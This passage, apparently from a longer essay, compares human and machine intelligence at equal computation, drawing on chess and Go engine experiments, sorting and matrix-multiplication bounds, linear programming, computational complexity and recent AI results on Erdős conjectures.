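Deutsch believes that people reached a similar threshold when they became able to create explanations, which made them what he calls universal explainers. If an idea were too long or complicated for a person, computers could supply the missing speed and memory. If people still could not understand it, part of the world would be impossible to explain, and Deutsch rejects that. On this view, an AI might understand things sooner than people, but it could not understand anything that people never could.

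The argument combines the ability to carry out any algorithm with the ability to form any possible explanation. Anyone who can follow simple instructions with pencil and paper has the first ability, given unlimited time and paper. This is well established, but it requires very little intelligence. A patient clerk could work through a program that plays perfect chess without knowing what chess is. The second ability would be much more impressive, but nobody knows how to test for it, because people can't list the ideas they are unable to have.

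*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, questions whether humans are general at all. The difficulty people have with longest paths supports this doubt. Deutsch could answer that a person can solve the problem indirectly by writing a program to search for the longest path. That answer is fair as long as the amount of computation doesn't matter.

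Two minds can be able to compute exactly the same things even though one needs far more computation to do so, and this difference is what matters in a comparison at equal computation. Suppose a person can add or multiply two numbers on paper every ten seconds. An H100 chip performs about 1e15 operations in one second, which would take this person 1e16 seconds, or more than 300 million years. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the person's brain performs the equivalent of 1e16 operations for each one it completes on paper, which makes the person about 1e16 times less efficient than the chip at this work.

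A difference in how much computation a task takes can also become a difference in what anyone achieves. If a proof would take a mathematician 10,000 years to find, no mathematician will find it, even if a human mind could in principle. Longer lives or more people might help with some proofs, but only if the work divides well. Humans and chimpanzees might differ mostly in memory, patience and speed of learning, but chimpanzees still won't discover algebra.

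Understanding a solution is also easier than finding it. Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, observes that people who watch the chess program AlphaZero can make sense of most of its moves, even though it plays far better than they do. This fits Deutsch's view that superior thinking need not be incomprehensible, but understanding AlphaZero's moves after seeing them doesn't enable people to beat it.

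Finally, people differ in what they can learn, so it is hard to say where the threshold lies. Many adults never master calculus, and very few could have invented quantum mechanics, even with a very long life and a good library. If all of them are universal explainers, the term covers an enormous range of ability, and there could be just as large a range above the best human. If only some of them are, Deutsch needs to explain which ability makes the difference and why more of it would not help further.

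### Good use of a limited brain

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, apply an idea much like Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality to human psychology. They ask which mental strategy gives the best results after subtracting the cost of thinking. In simplified form:

h* = argmax [expected value of the result − expected cost of time and effort], taken over every strategy h in H

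H is the set of strategies that a human brain can carry out, and h* is the best of them. A person who uses h* may still make mistakes, because avoiding them would take more time or effort than it is worth.

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), for example, models a person who decides by imagining possible outcomes, each sampled from the person's beliefs. In a simple version, one of two options is right, and the evidence gives option A a probability p of being right. Perfect reasoning would always choose the more probable option. The person instead imagines one or more outcomes, each of which favours A with probability p, and chooses the option that most of them favour.

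If p is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, a perfect reasoner picks the right option 75 per cent of the time. The table shows how well the person does if imagining an outcome takes one second and acting on the decision takes ten.

| Imagined outcomes | Right decisions | Right decisions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 218 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 194 |
| 9 | 72.7% | 138 |
| 101 | 74.8% | 24 |

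A single sample already achieves most of the possible accuracy, and time is better spent on the next decision than on more samples. One sample remains the best choice until acting takes 39 times as long as imagining an outcome. Humans would also be fairly close to the ceiling on this task, since a machine that calculated p exactly and instantly, but acted no faster, would make 270 right decisions an hour, 24 per cent more than the person.

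The model may also explain a common result in guessing experiments. If a light comes on at the left 70 per cent of the time and at the right 30 per cent, many people guess "left" about 70 per cent of the time, as they would if they decided by a single sample. They are right on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of rounds, while always guessing "left" would be right on 70 per cent. Always guessing "left" also takes less thought, so over a long series of rounds, deciding by a single sample is hard to defend as the best use of time.

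Researchers also have some freedom in choosing the costs. If someone in the imagined-outcomes task used three samples, researchers could call this optimal by assuming that acting takes between 39 and 95 times as long as imagining an outcome. A claim that people are near-optimal is convincing only if researchers measure the costs separately, before they look at the behaviour.

Even when the claim is true, it concerns the best use of the brain's own operations. An engineer could use a slide rule perfectly and still be much slower than a student with a calculator. The set H contains only strategies that people can carry out, while the best program for a machine is chosen from everything the machine can run. If imagining one outcome occupies a whole brain for a second, it takes about 1e15 FLOP by Carlsmith's estimate. For a simple choice between two options, a computer could draw a sample with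 perhaps a hundred operations, or calculate the probability directly.

The comparison is less one-sided when the outcome is complicated. Imagining how a friend will react to bad news involves memories, language and an understanding of people, and the brain may need much of its capacity to do it well. Resource-rational analysis can't show how few operations such a task requires, because it takes the brain's operations as given.

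### Differences between people

People have roughly the same hardware but very different abilities. A leading mathematician can solve problems that most people could not solve in a lifetime, yet most adult brains differ in volume by less than a factor of two. In a meta-analysis, Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, which means that volume accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in IQ.

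On tasks where some people do much better than most, typical people must be far below the best performance possible with a brain's worth of computation. Some of the gap between the two groups comes from decades of training, but training also gets more out of the same brain. This is one of the few arguments that directly compare minds using about the same amount of computation.

The best mathematician alive is the best of about eight billion people, few of whom ever had the chance to become mathematicians. If ability follows a normal distribution, we would expect the best person in a population ten times as large to be better by about a third of a standard deviation. This gives no reason to think that the current best is at a limit. However, the estimate assumes that the distribution keeps the same shape at the extreme, and it can't show how far a machine with a different design could go.

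Small differences between people are harder to interpret, because people can perform alike either when they are all close to the best possible performance or when they share the same weakness. Smith remarks that Terence Tao, whom he calls the greatest living mathematician, seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would sound like a fairly smart normal person when choosing a restaurant. Perhaps it isn't possible to choose restaurants much better than people already do. But nearly everyone is also about equally bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers mentally, and far better performance is possible at that task.

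### The minimum for a civilisation

The evolutionary argument starts from how quickly civilisation appeared. According to Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?*, brains like a rat's took about 50 million years to become brains like a chimpanzee's, and another 5 million years to become human. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, too recently for evolution to have made more than minor changes.

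If a less intelligent ancestor of humans had been able to start a civilisation, it would have done so. The first species to start one should therefore be only just intelligent enough to do it. Technically Exists concludes that humans have roughly the minimum intelligence for civilisation and are probably far below the maximum that physics allows, since it would be a coincidence if the minimum and the maximum were the same.

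The start of farming is only a rough guide to when humans became intelligent enough for it. Windows On Theory's *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a reply to an earlier essay by Chollet, gives *Homo sapiens* an age of about 200,000 years, which would mean the species spent about 94 per cent of its history without farming. People then began to farm independently in several parts of the world, within a few thousand years of one another and soon after the last ice age. Their common ancestors had lived tens of thousands of years earlier and were probably already intelligent enough to farm. They may have lacked a stable climate, a larger population or accumulated knowledge, in which case humans could have been well above the minimum intelligence needed for a long time.

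Human intelligence may also have stopped increasing because greater intelligence has disadvantages. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. Large heads make birth dangerous, and children depend on adults for many years while they learn. If these disadvantages already outweighed the benefits of more intelligence, people would have stayed at about the same level even without civilisation. Humans might then be close to the best design for an ape that has to find its own food, but an AI developer can use more energy and build a machine whose size is not limited by birth.

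The evolutionary argument makes it unlikely that humans happen to be exactly at the top, but knowing the minimum isn't enough to work out the maximum. The argument is compatible with a ceiling twice as high as human performance or one a million times as high. Similarly, the first animals to leave the water moved clumsily on land, and nobody could have calculated from their walking how fast a descendant like the cheetah would run.

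The comparison between chimpanzees and humans also has little to do with equal computation. A contributor to Astral Codex Ten argues that evolution seems to have done little between the two except enlarge the brain, which is about three times the size in humans. The contributor's reasons are that a few million years is too short to invent a new way of thinking and that the human brain has no obviously new part for it. If size explains most of the difference, humans do better because they have more hardware running similar software, and the comparison gives no estimate of what better software could do on hardware equal to one human brain.

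## Chess and Go

In chess, we can measure how much better newer programs play on the same hardware. The rules define success, people and programs have played millions of recorded games, and anyone can run a new program at the speed of an old computer. Such experiments suggest that a program can match a world champion using far less computation than even low estimates of what a brain uses.

### Perfect play and solved games

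A game of chess ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so every position has a definite result if neither player makes a mistake from then on. A perfect player never makes a move that changes this result for the worse. Solving a game means working out the result, and *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result from the starting position but not a strategy that achieves it. In Hex, for example, the first player can always win, but on large boards nobody knows the winning strategy. A game is weakly solved if we also know the strategy, and strongly solved if we know the result of every position that can arise.

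Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers and found that it is a draw. Checkers has about 5e20 positions, too many to examine one by one, so they worked from both ends of the game. They began with a single piece on the board, where the result is obvious, and added pieces until they knew the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Their programs also searched forward from the opening until every line that mattered reached one of those positions. They could skip most lines because, for example, proving that Black can at least draw requires only one good Black move in each position.

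The forward search examined roughly 1e14 positions. If each took 1,000 to 10,000 operations, the search took 1e17 to 1e18 operations, which a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would perform in 2 to 17 minutes. This excludes the endgame tables, which took years to compute. Still, nobody could carry out such a proof in their head in a lifetime.

The best human checkers player was already close to perfect play, at least as measured by losses. Marion Tinsley, the greatest player ever, lost three games between 1950 and 1991, and a perfect player would have lost none. The proof that perfect play leads to a draw also agreed with human analysis of the main lines, apart from minor human errors. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues report that by 1996 their program Chinook was much stronger than any person. Both can be true partly because perfect play guarantees only a draw. Winning depends on the opponent's mistakes,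 and players can differ in how much they provoke them.

Chess is far larger, with between 1e40 and 1e50 positions, and nobody has solved it. Most experts expect it to be a draw too. Computers have solved every position with up to seven pieces, but a game starts with 32.

### Ratings, and why draws limit them

Because we can't compare chess players with a perfect player, we compare them with one another. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is D higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

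E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player with a rating lead of 400 has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91 per game, or about 91 points from 100 games. With a lead of 800, the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01) = 0.99, or 99 points from 100 games. A player who scores more than expected gains rating points, and one who scores less loses them.

Stockfish, the strongest chess program, was rated 3,652 in April 2026 on a list for games with 15 minutes per 40 moves, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Leela Chess Zero, which relies more heavily on a neural network, was rated 3,444. Magnus Carlsen is the highest-rated human, at 2,804, and no other human is above 2,800, according to Sportal.bg's *Caruana Is Number 2 in the World Again*. Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882.

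If both lists used the same scale, Stockfish's lead of 848 points over Carlsen would mean an expected score of 99.2 per cent, or about one draw in 66 games and no losses. But a rating describes results only within the group of players who produced it, and top engines rarely play rated games against people. Stockfish's rating also varies between engine lists. In February 2026 CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess engines, gave Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,103 for Fischer Random, a form of chess in which the pieces start in shuffled positions.

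Draws limit how high a perfect player's rating could go. Suppose the perfect player never loses, but a certain opponent manages to draw a share d of their games. The perfect player then scores 1 − d/2 per game, and solving the Elo formula for the lead gives

D = 400 × log₁₀((2 − d)/d)

| Games the opponent draws | Perfect player's score | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 920 |
| 10% | 95% | 512 |
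| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |

If Stockfish drew nine of every ten games against a perfect player and lost the tenth, the perfect player's rating would settle only 35 points above Stockfish's. An opponent who drew every game against the perfect player would have the same rating, even if one of them understood the game much better than the other.

Even a single draw can lower a top player's rating. *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, scored 5.5 out of 6 against much weaker opponents in 2025 and lost 3.4 rating points. Ratings at that level change by ten times the difference between the actual and expected scores, so his expected score was 5.84.

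Nobody knows how far the engines are from perfect play. *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026) gives the results of 27,000 games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and other engines. Stockfish won 33 per cent, drew 62 per cent and lost 5 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. A perfect player would never lose from a drawn position, so the losses suggest that Stockfish still makes mistakes. However, engine testers often choose unbalanced openings to reduce the number of draws, and some of those openings may be lost against correct play.

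### A modern program on an old computer

Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 480 special-purpose chess chips. It examined 200 million positions a second, according to Coding Horror's *Chess*. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how much of that hardware a better program would have needed. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but nobody has written a good enough program.

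Hippke imitated slower processors by limiting the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, could examine. He simulated 10,000 matches against slower versions of the program and against older engines, which he used to calibrate the ratings. He used published benchmarks to convert the program's speed into millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and to find when processors of that speed went on sale.

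At about 100,000 MIPS, the speed of a desktop computer in 2019, Stockfish 8 had a rating of around 3,400. Its rating fell to 2,850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. The 486-DX4-100, a desktop processor from 1994, runs at 70 MIPS. With the right program, an ordinary computer could therefore have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue beat him.

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke repeated the work by measuring positions per second directly. Each row of this selection from his results allows the program four times as many positions as the row above:

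| Positions examined per move | Rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1,903 | |
| 17,100 | 2,439 | 536 |
| 68,300 | 2,802 | 363 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 228 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 175 |
| 4.4 million | 3,268 | 63 |
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | 34 |

Stockfish 8 reaches a rating of 2,850 by examining about 80,000 positions per move. Deep Blue would have examined about 36 billion in a three-minute move, more than 400,000 times as many. Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, seems to need about 370,000 positions per move for the same rating, so the number needed was still falling quickly in the years before Stockfish 8.

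Hippke's second attempt moved the date for matching Kasparov from 1994 to 1997, which he considers closer to reality. But the processor speeds he reports suggest a date before 1997. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examined 6,200 positions a second. In the 22.5 seconds per move that he uses for calibration, it would examine about 140,000 positions, enough for a rating near 2,980. A date in the mid-1990s seems reasonable, but the exact year is uncertain.

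The imitation of old hardware was also imperfect. Hippke gave Stockfish one gigabyte of memory, which he says was almost unheard of on a 486. On the other hand, programmers could probably have made it faster by adapting it to the old processor. The ratings come from games between programs, and we don't know exactly how they would translate into results against Kasparov.

The gains at the bottom of the table are small largely because of limits in Stockfish 8 itself, rather than because it was approaching perfect play. Hippke notes that by 2020 Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger at the same speed.

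### Seven orders of magnitude

A speed of 68 MIPS is about 1e8 operations a second. The difference between an instruction and a floating-point operation is small on this scale. The central estimate for the brain is 1e15, so the program matched Kasparov with about seven orders of magnitude less computation. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 1e13 to 1e17, gives a difference of five to nine orders of magnitude. Both players have the same time on the clock, so the ratio also holds for the whole game.

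This compares two players of about the same strength. We can give a program more computation to see how much better it could be. On the desktop computer from 2019, Stockfish 8 was 550 points above Kasparov and would be expected to score about 96 per cent against him. That computer performs about 1e11 operations a second, which is still only a ten-thousandth of the central estimate for a brain.

Getting from 1e11 to 1e15 takes about 13 doublings. The last doubling that Hippke measured added 14 points, so even if returns stopped diminishing, 13 more would add fewer than 200. The program needs millions of times fewer operations than the champion to play equally well. If it uses more, up to equal computation, it leads by several hundred rating points, and draws limit how large that lead can grow.

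One objection is that Stockfish can only play chess, while Kasparov can also hold a conversation and cross a road. A program that did everything a person does would need far more than 1e8 operations a second. Language models, which are more general, have been much less efficient at chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported in April 2026 that no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words. The chess result covers only one task, so it doesn't show that an old desktop computer could match all human abilities.

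Most of Kasparov's brain also wasn't working on chess. If only 1 per cent of it was, the central estimate of the gap falls from seven orders of magnitude to five, and the range becomes three to seven. The gap would close completely only if chess used about a ten-millionth of his brain, or around 9,000 of its 86 billion neurons, which is hard to believe of someone concentrating on a championship game.

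Including the computation used to design the program makes a larger difference. Suppose the design took a hundred years of work by human programmers. Their brains would have performed about 3e24 operations, compared with about 1e24 for thirty years of a champion's life. Testing also takes computation, since developers play thousands of fast games to check each change. If the aim were to produce a single chess player, the program might have no advantage. But developers do this work only once, however many copies of the program people run. The count for Kasparov's brain also leaves out the work of the earlier players he learned from, just as the count for the 486 leaves out the programmers' work.

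### How much of the advantage is speed

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say machines far outperform people at chess because people calculate slowly. They think few real-world tasks require fast calculation, so they expect AI to outperform people by so much in few other tasks.

The old desktop computer performs far fewer operations in total than a brain, but it performs them quickly one after another and can use nearly all of them to examine positions. Neurons are slow and work in parallel. If a person took five seconds to examine each position, the 80,000 positions that Stockfish 8 needs to match Kasparov would take almost five days per move, and the 17.5 million in the last row of the table would take nearly three years.

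*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to test this explanation. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to play chess without searching through future moves. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. At 50 milliseconds per estimate, the 15.3 billion estimates would take one copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. The network, which has 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), learned to predict these estimates. To play, it predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and chooses the move with the highest chance.

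The network couldn't just remember the answers, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. It reached a rating of 2,895 against people in blitz (fast chess) on Lichess, and Ruoss and colleagues describe this as grandmaster level. Lichess ratings are not comparable with Carlsen's rating of 2,804, so this doesn't show that the network could beat the best humans.

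The network also won without performing more operations than its opponents. A network of this kind needs about two operations per parameter for each symbol in its input. With 79 symbols and around 30 legal moves to evaluate, choosing a move takes about 1.3e12 operations. By the central estimate, a person who thinks for five seconds uses 5e15, almost 4,000 times as many. Information also passes through only 16 layers in sequence, whereas a brain has time for far more than 16 successive steps in five seconds.

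Training the network took about 5e21 operations, which a brain performs in about two months. This estimate is based on the roughly 4e10 examples the network saw and the usual assumption that learning from an example takes three times as much computation as evaluating it. No person could study 10 million games in a lifetime, so the network's advantage in training was access to far more experience.

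Against other programs on Lichess, however, its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons. Programs play on in losing positions where people often resign, and the network sometimes fails to finish off a won game. Its only input is the current position, so it may switch back and forth between two winning plans. People and programs also mostly play within their own groups, so the two ratings may not be comparable. Finally, the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do. In the tested version, when the network's five best moves all appeared to be winning, Stockfish checked them and chose one.

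Search still makes a large difference. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, Leela Chess Zero was rated 2,418 when it used only its network to evaluate the position after each possible move, and 440 points higher when it could run 400 simulated continuations per move. Stockfish, with 1.5 seconds per move, was even stronger.

Later networks play better without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes one that recognises fortresses, which are defensive positions that the opponent can't break down even with extra pieces. Fortresses are hard to recognise by calculation alone, because the attacker can keep making moves for a long time without achieving anything. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes another Leela network as grandmaster-level without search,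 although in the paper's own test against a human, the network played only five games, winning all of them against a player rated above 2,100.

Speed therefore explains much of the engines' lead over the best humans, but a machine can reach grandmaster level without fast search during the game. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that the DeepMind network learned from a program that searches quickly, so fast calculation during training can produce good judgement that later works without it. A machine may gain an advantage this way even in a task that requires no fast calculation to perform.

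### Go

Handicap stones measure superiority in Go more directly than ratings do. The weaker player places extra stones on the board before the game starts, and the number needed for an even contest shows the difference in strength. Draws are rare because the usual scoring rules add half a point to one side. In January 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, a two-stone handicap and won. One game can't establish the size of the lead, but professionals would normally expect to beat any human with a two-stone handicap in their favor.

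The same kind of program can also lose to people in ways that no professional would. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring because KataGo detects the danger too late. The attack worked even when KataGo made ten million visits per move, a measure of how much it searches. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

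KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new variants of the attack that beat a December 2023 version of KataGo in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits per move. Another variant beat a May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits per move. A human can easily play the resulting positions correctly.

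Ratings and handicaps measure a program's average performance against opponents who play normally. KataGo can be far above the best humans by that measure and still make gross errors in positions that such opponents rarely create. A perfect player would not make these errors, so KataGo's defeats show that a program could play better than KataGo does, even if ordinary games against people would never reveal the weakness.

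## Algorithms and mathematics

For some computing problems, mathematicians have proved that every correct method needs at least a certain number of steps. This lower bound holds for any mind or machine, however intelligent. By contrast, nobody knows how strong perfect chess or Go would be, so those games can't show how far people are from the best possible play.

### Sorting

Suppose someone has to put a list of items in order and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. Three items have six possible orders. A comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons can produce only four different sequences of results, too few to tell six orders apart. Some lists of three items will therefore need a third comparison. In general, n items have n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, and k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k of them, so

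2^k ≥ n!, or k ≥ log₂(n!)

Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them needs at least about 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and then merges them by repeatedly comparing the first remaining item of each. It needs at most 18.95 million comparisons, so no intelligence could reduce its worst case by more than about 2.5 per cent.

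A person who sorted a million cards this way, making one comparison a second without a break, would finish in about seven months and use close to the fewest comparisons possible. But by Carlsmith's central estimate, the person's brain would perform about 1e15 operations per comparison, while a computer might need a hundred. The person would therefore use about 13 orders of magnitude more computation than necessary.

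Radix sort avoids the limit by reading digits instead of comparing items. To sort six-digit numbers, it puts them into ten piles according to the last digit, collects the piles in order, and repeats this for each of the other digits. Sorting a million numbers this way takes six rounds and six million placements, with no comparisons. Reading a digit has ten possible results, while a comparison has two, so each step provides more information. With a thousand piles, one for each possible group of three digits, two rounds are enough. Without advance information about the numbers, any method must still look at each one at least once, so this task also has a lower bound, though a much smaller one.

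### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication is a better example of people leaving a lot of room for improvement. A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two matrices that each have n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method calculates each of the n² entries in the answer by multiplying n pairs of numbers and adding the results. That takes n³ multiplications.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), the German mathematician Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices requires eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven. The reduction grows with size because a large matrix can be treated as a two-by-two table of smaller matrices, each of which can be divided again. Every time the matrix width n doubles, the number of multiplications rises by a factor of seven instead of eight.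 For n = 1,024, which is ten doublings, the total falls from 1.07 billion to 282 million. Strassen's method needs extra additions, but adding two matrices takes only n² steps, so these matter much less for large matrices.

Researchers measure progress by the exponent ω (omega), the lowest power of n that describes how the number of steps grows for very large n × n matrices. It can't be less than 2 because just writing down the answer takes n² steps (Quanta Magazine, *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal*, 2024). The table shows how the best proven value has changed and how far each method would be from n² steps for matrices with a million rows, ignoring constant factors.

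| Year | Exponent | Multiple of n² steps at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 1,000,000 |
| 1969 | 2.807 | 70,000 |
| 1986 | 2.479 | 750 |
| 1990 | 2.376 | 180 |
| August 2026 | 2.3712 | 169 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 32 |

Between 1990 and August 2026, specialists lowered the known upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent by less than 0.005. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) made the last of those improvements in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, reducing the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 with help from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs. Two months later, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, an improvement about 25 times as large as all the progress of the previous 36 years. The earlier slow progress had mostly reflected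 the limits of one family of methods, rather than a bound close to the lowest possible value.

The new proof starts from polynomials, expressions such as 3 + 2z + 5z², which computers can multiply cheaply. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned it into an explicit algorithm. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial by several others. Pass encodes the others so that c multiplications produce c + 2 useful results, at the cost of making each encoded polynomial one coefficient longer. Repeating the trick many times, and applying it to all three dimensions of a matrix product, gives any exponent above

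(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is 2.367, already lower than the August record. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

Other mathematicians have worked through the upper bound and extended it. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) both give versions that work for every number system in which division is possible. The first paper also proves that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4, though a different technique might. In November 2026 OpenAI claimed to have a computer-checked proof that no technique can. Leading mathematicians had not reviewed the claim by the end of that month, and most researchers had expected the true value to be 2. If the claim is right, the best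 known exponent went from an apparent plateau to its lowest possible value in less than two months.

None of this makes real computers faster. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because its constant factors are so large that it would be faster only for matrices far bigger than any computer can store. Methods for small blocks are closer to practical use. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers (numbers that can include the square root of −1) with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for two rounds of Strassen's method. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers a month later.

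The new method, repeated five times, multiplies matrices with 1,024 rows using 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. But additions still matter at that size, and according to *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026), the best version needs 204 operations besides multiplications for each four-by-four block. If both methods divide the matrix down to single numbers, the new one uses fewer operations in total than the most efficient form of Strassen's only above about a million rows. The new method, which had eluded mathematicians for 56 years, therefore saves little or no computation on matrices of ordinary size.

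### Linear programming

Better algorithms can save far more computation in practice. Linear programming finds the best plan when the goal and the restrictions are simple sums, for example the most profitable mix of products for a factory with limited labour and materials. The mathematician Martin Grötschel described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

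With the software of 2003, the computer of 1988 would have solved Grötschel's problem in about 17 hours instead of 82 years. Human researchers achieved this more than 10,000-fold gain at equal computation in 15 years. The figures cover only one problem, so they don't show the average gain, but the experts of 1988 were clearly far from the best possible performance on it.

### Limits from computational complexity

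For many other problems, such as planning timetables or finding the shortest route through a set of cities, every known method that guarantees the best answer can require work that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) includes computational complexity among six reasons to doubt a technological singularity, in which machines improve themselves ever faster. Walsh doubts that AI would undergo runaway growth, but he does not deny that it could become superhuman, as Yampolskiy (2017) notes in his reply, *The Singularity May Be Near*.

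Even a large gain in efficiency can make only slightly larger problems solvable. Suppose a system solves a puzzle with yes-or-no variables by trying every combination. Each extra variable doubles the work, so a system that is a thousand times more efficient can handle only about ten more variables, since 2^10 is 1,024. If people can solve the puzzle with 50 variables, this system can solve it with about 60, and a system a million times more efficient can solve it with about 70.

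The calculation assumes that the better system uses the same method more efficiently. A different method can change how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. Suppose the task is to find out whether some of 40 given numbers add up to a particular total. Trying every selection means checking 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, sums. A faster method is to split the numbers into two groups of 20, list the roughly one million sums each group can produce, sort both lists, and look for one sum from each that together give the total. This takes about 40 million steps, some 25,000 times fewer. With a trillion steps and enough memory, the second method could handle about 68 numbers instead of 40.

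Complexity theorists also haven't proved that exponential growth is unavoidable for these problems, though most believe it is. This open question is known as P versus NP. Even if they are right, that would apply to the worst cases, which may be rare. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs on which the simplex method, the standard algorithm of the time, takes an exponential number of steps. Companies kept using it because their problems are hardly ever like that. Similarly, in 2006 researchers found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. The number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits, but they could rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

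Approximate answers are often good enough too. A delivery company loses little if its route is 1 per cent longer than the best one. But for some problems, even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. One such problem is to satisfy as many conditions as possible from a long list, where each condition holds if at least one of its three yes-or-no variables has the right value. Random guessing satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing a noticeably larger share is as hard as solving the problem exactly, even on lists where all the conditions can hold at once.

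Walsh's argument is therefore strongest for problems designed to be hard, such as breaking a good code, and weaker for problems that come from nature or business. It also applies to people as much as to machines. Even if neither can handle more than a small number of variables, people may use more computation than necessary to reach that limit.

### Open problems in mathematics

Searching for a mathematical proof can also be infeasible in the worst case, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Yet AI systems have recently found proofs that mathematicians had missed for decades. Most of these results came from AI companies. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that "successes are announced and failures are not," and point out that we rarely know how many problems a company tried, how much it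 spent, or how much mathematicians helped.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In August 2026, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the site's unsolved problems for a test of AI, based on their interest and difficulty. An AI had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and no human help or internet access.

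Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, while the other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. The two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. The whole run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Less systematic attempts by Astra, many with larger budgets, brought the number of solved conjectures to five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

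Astra's success depended much more on the problem than on luck. It solved one of the five conjectures in all six attempts and another in all four attempts, but all 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures failed. These scores may understate its mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture earlier in 2026, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long.

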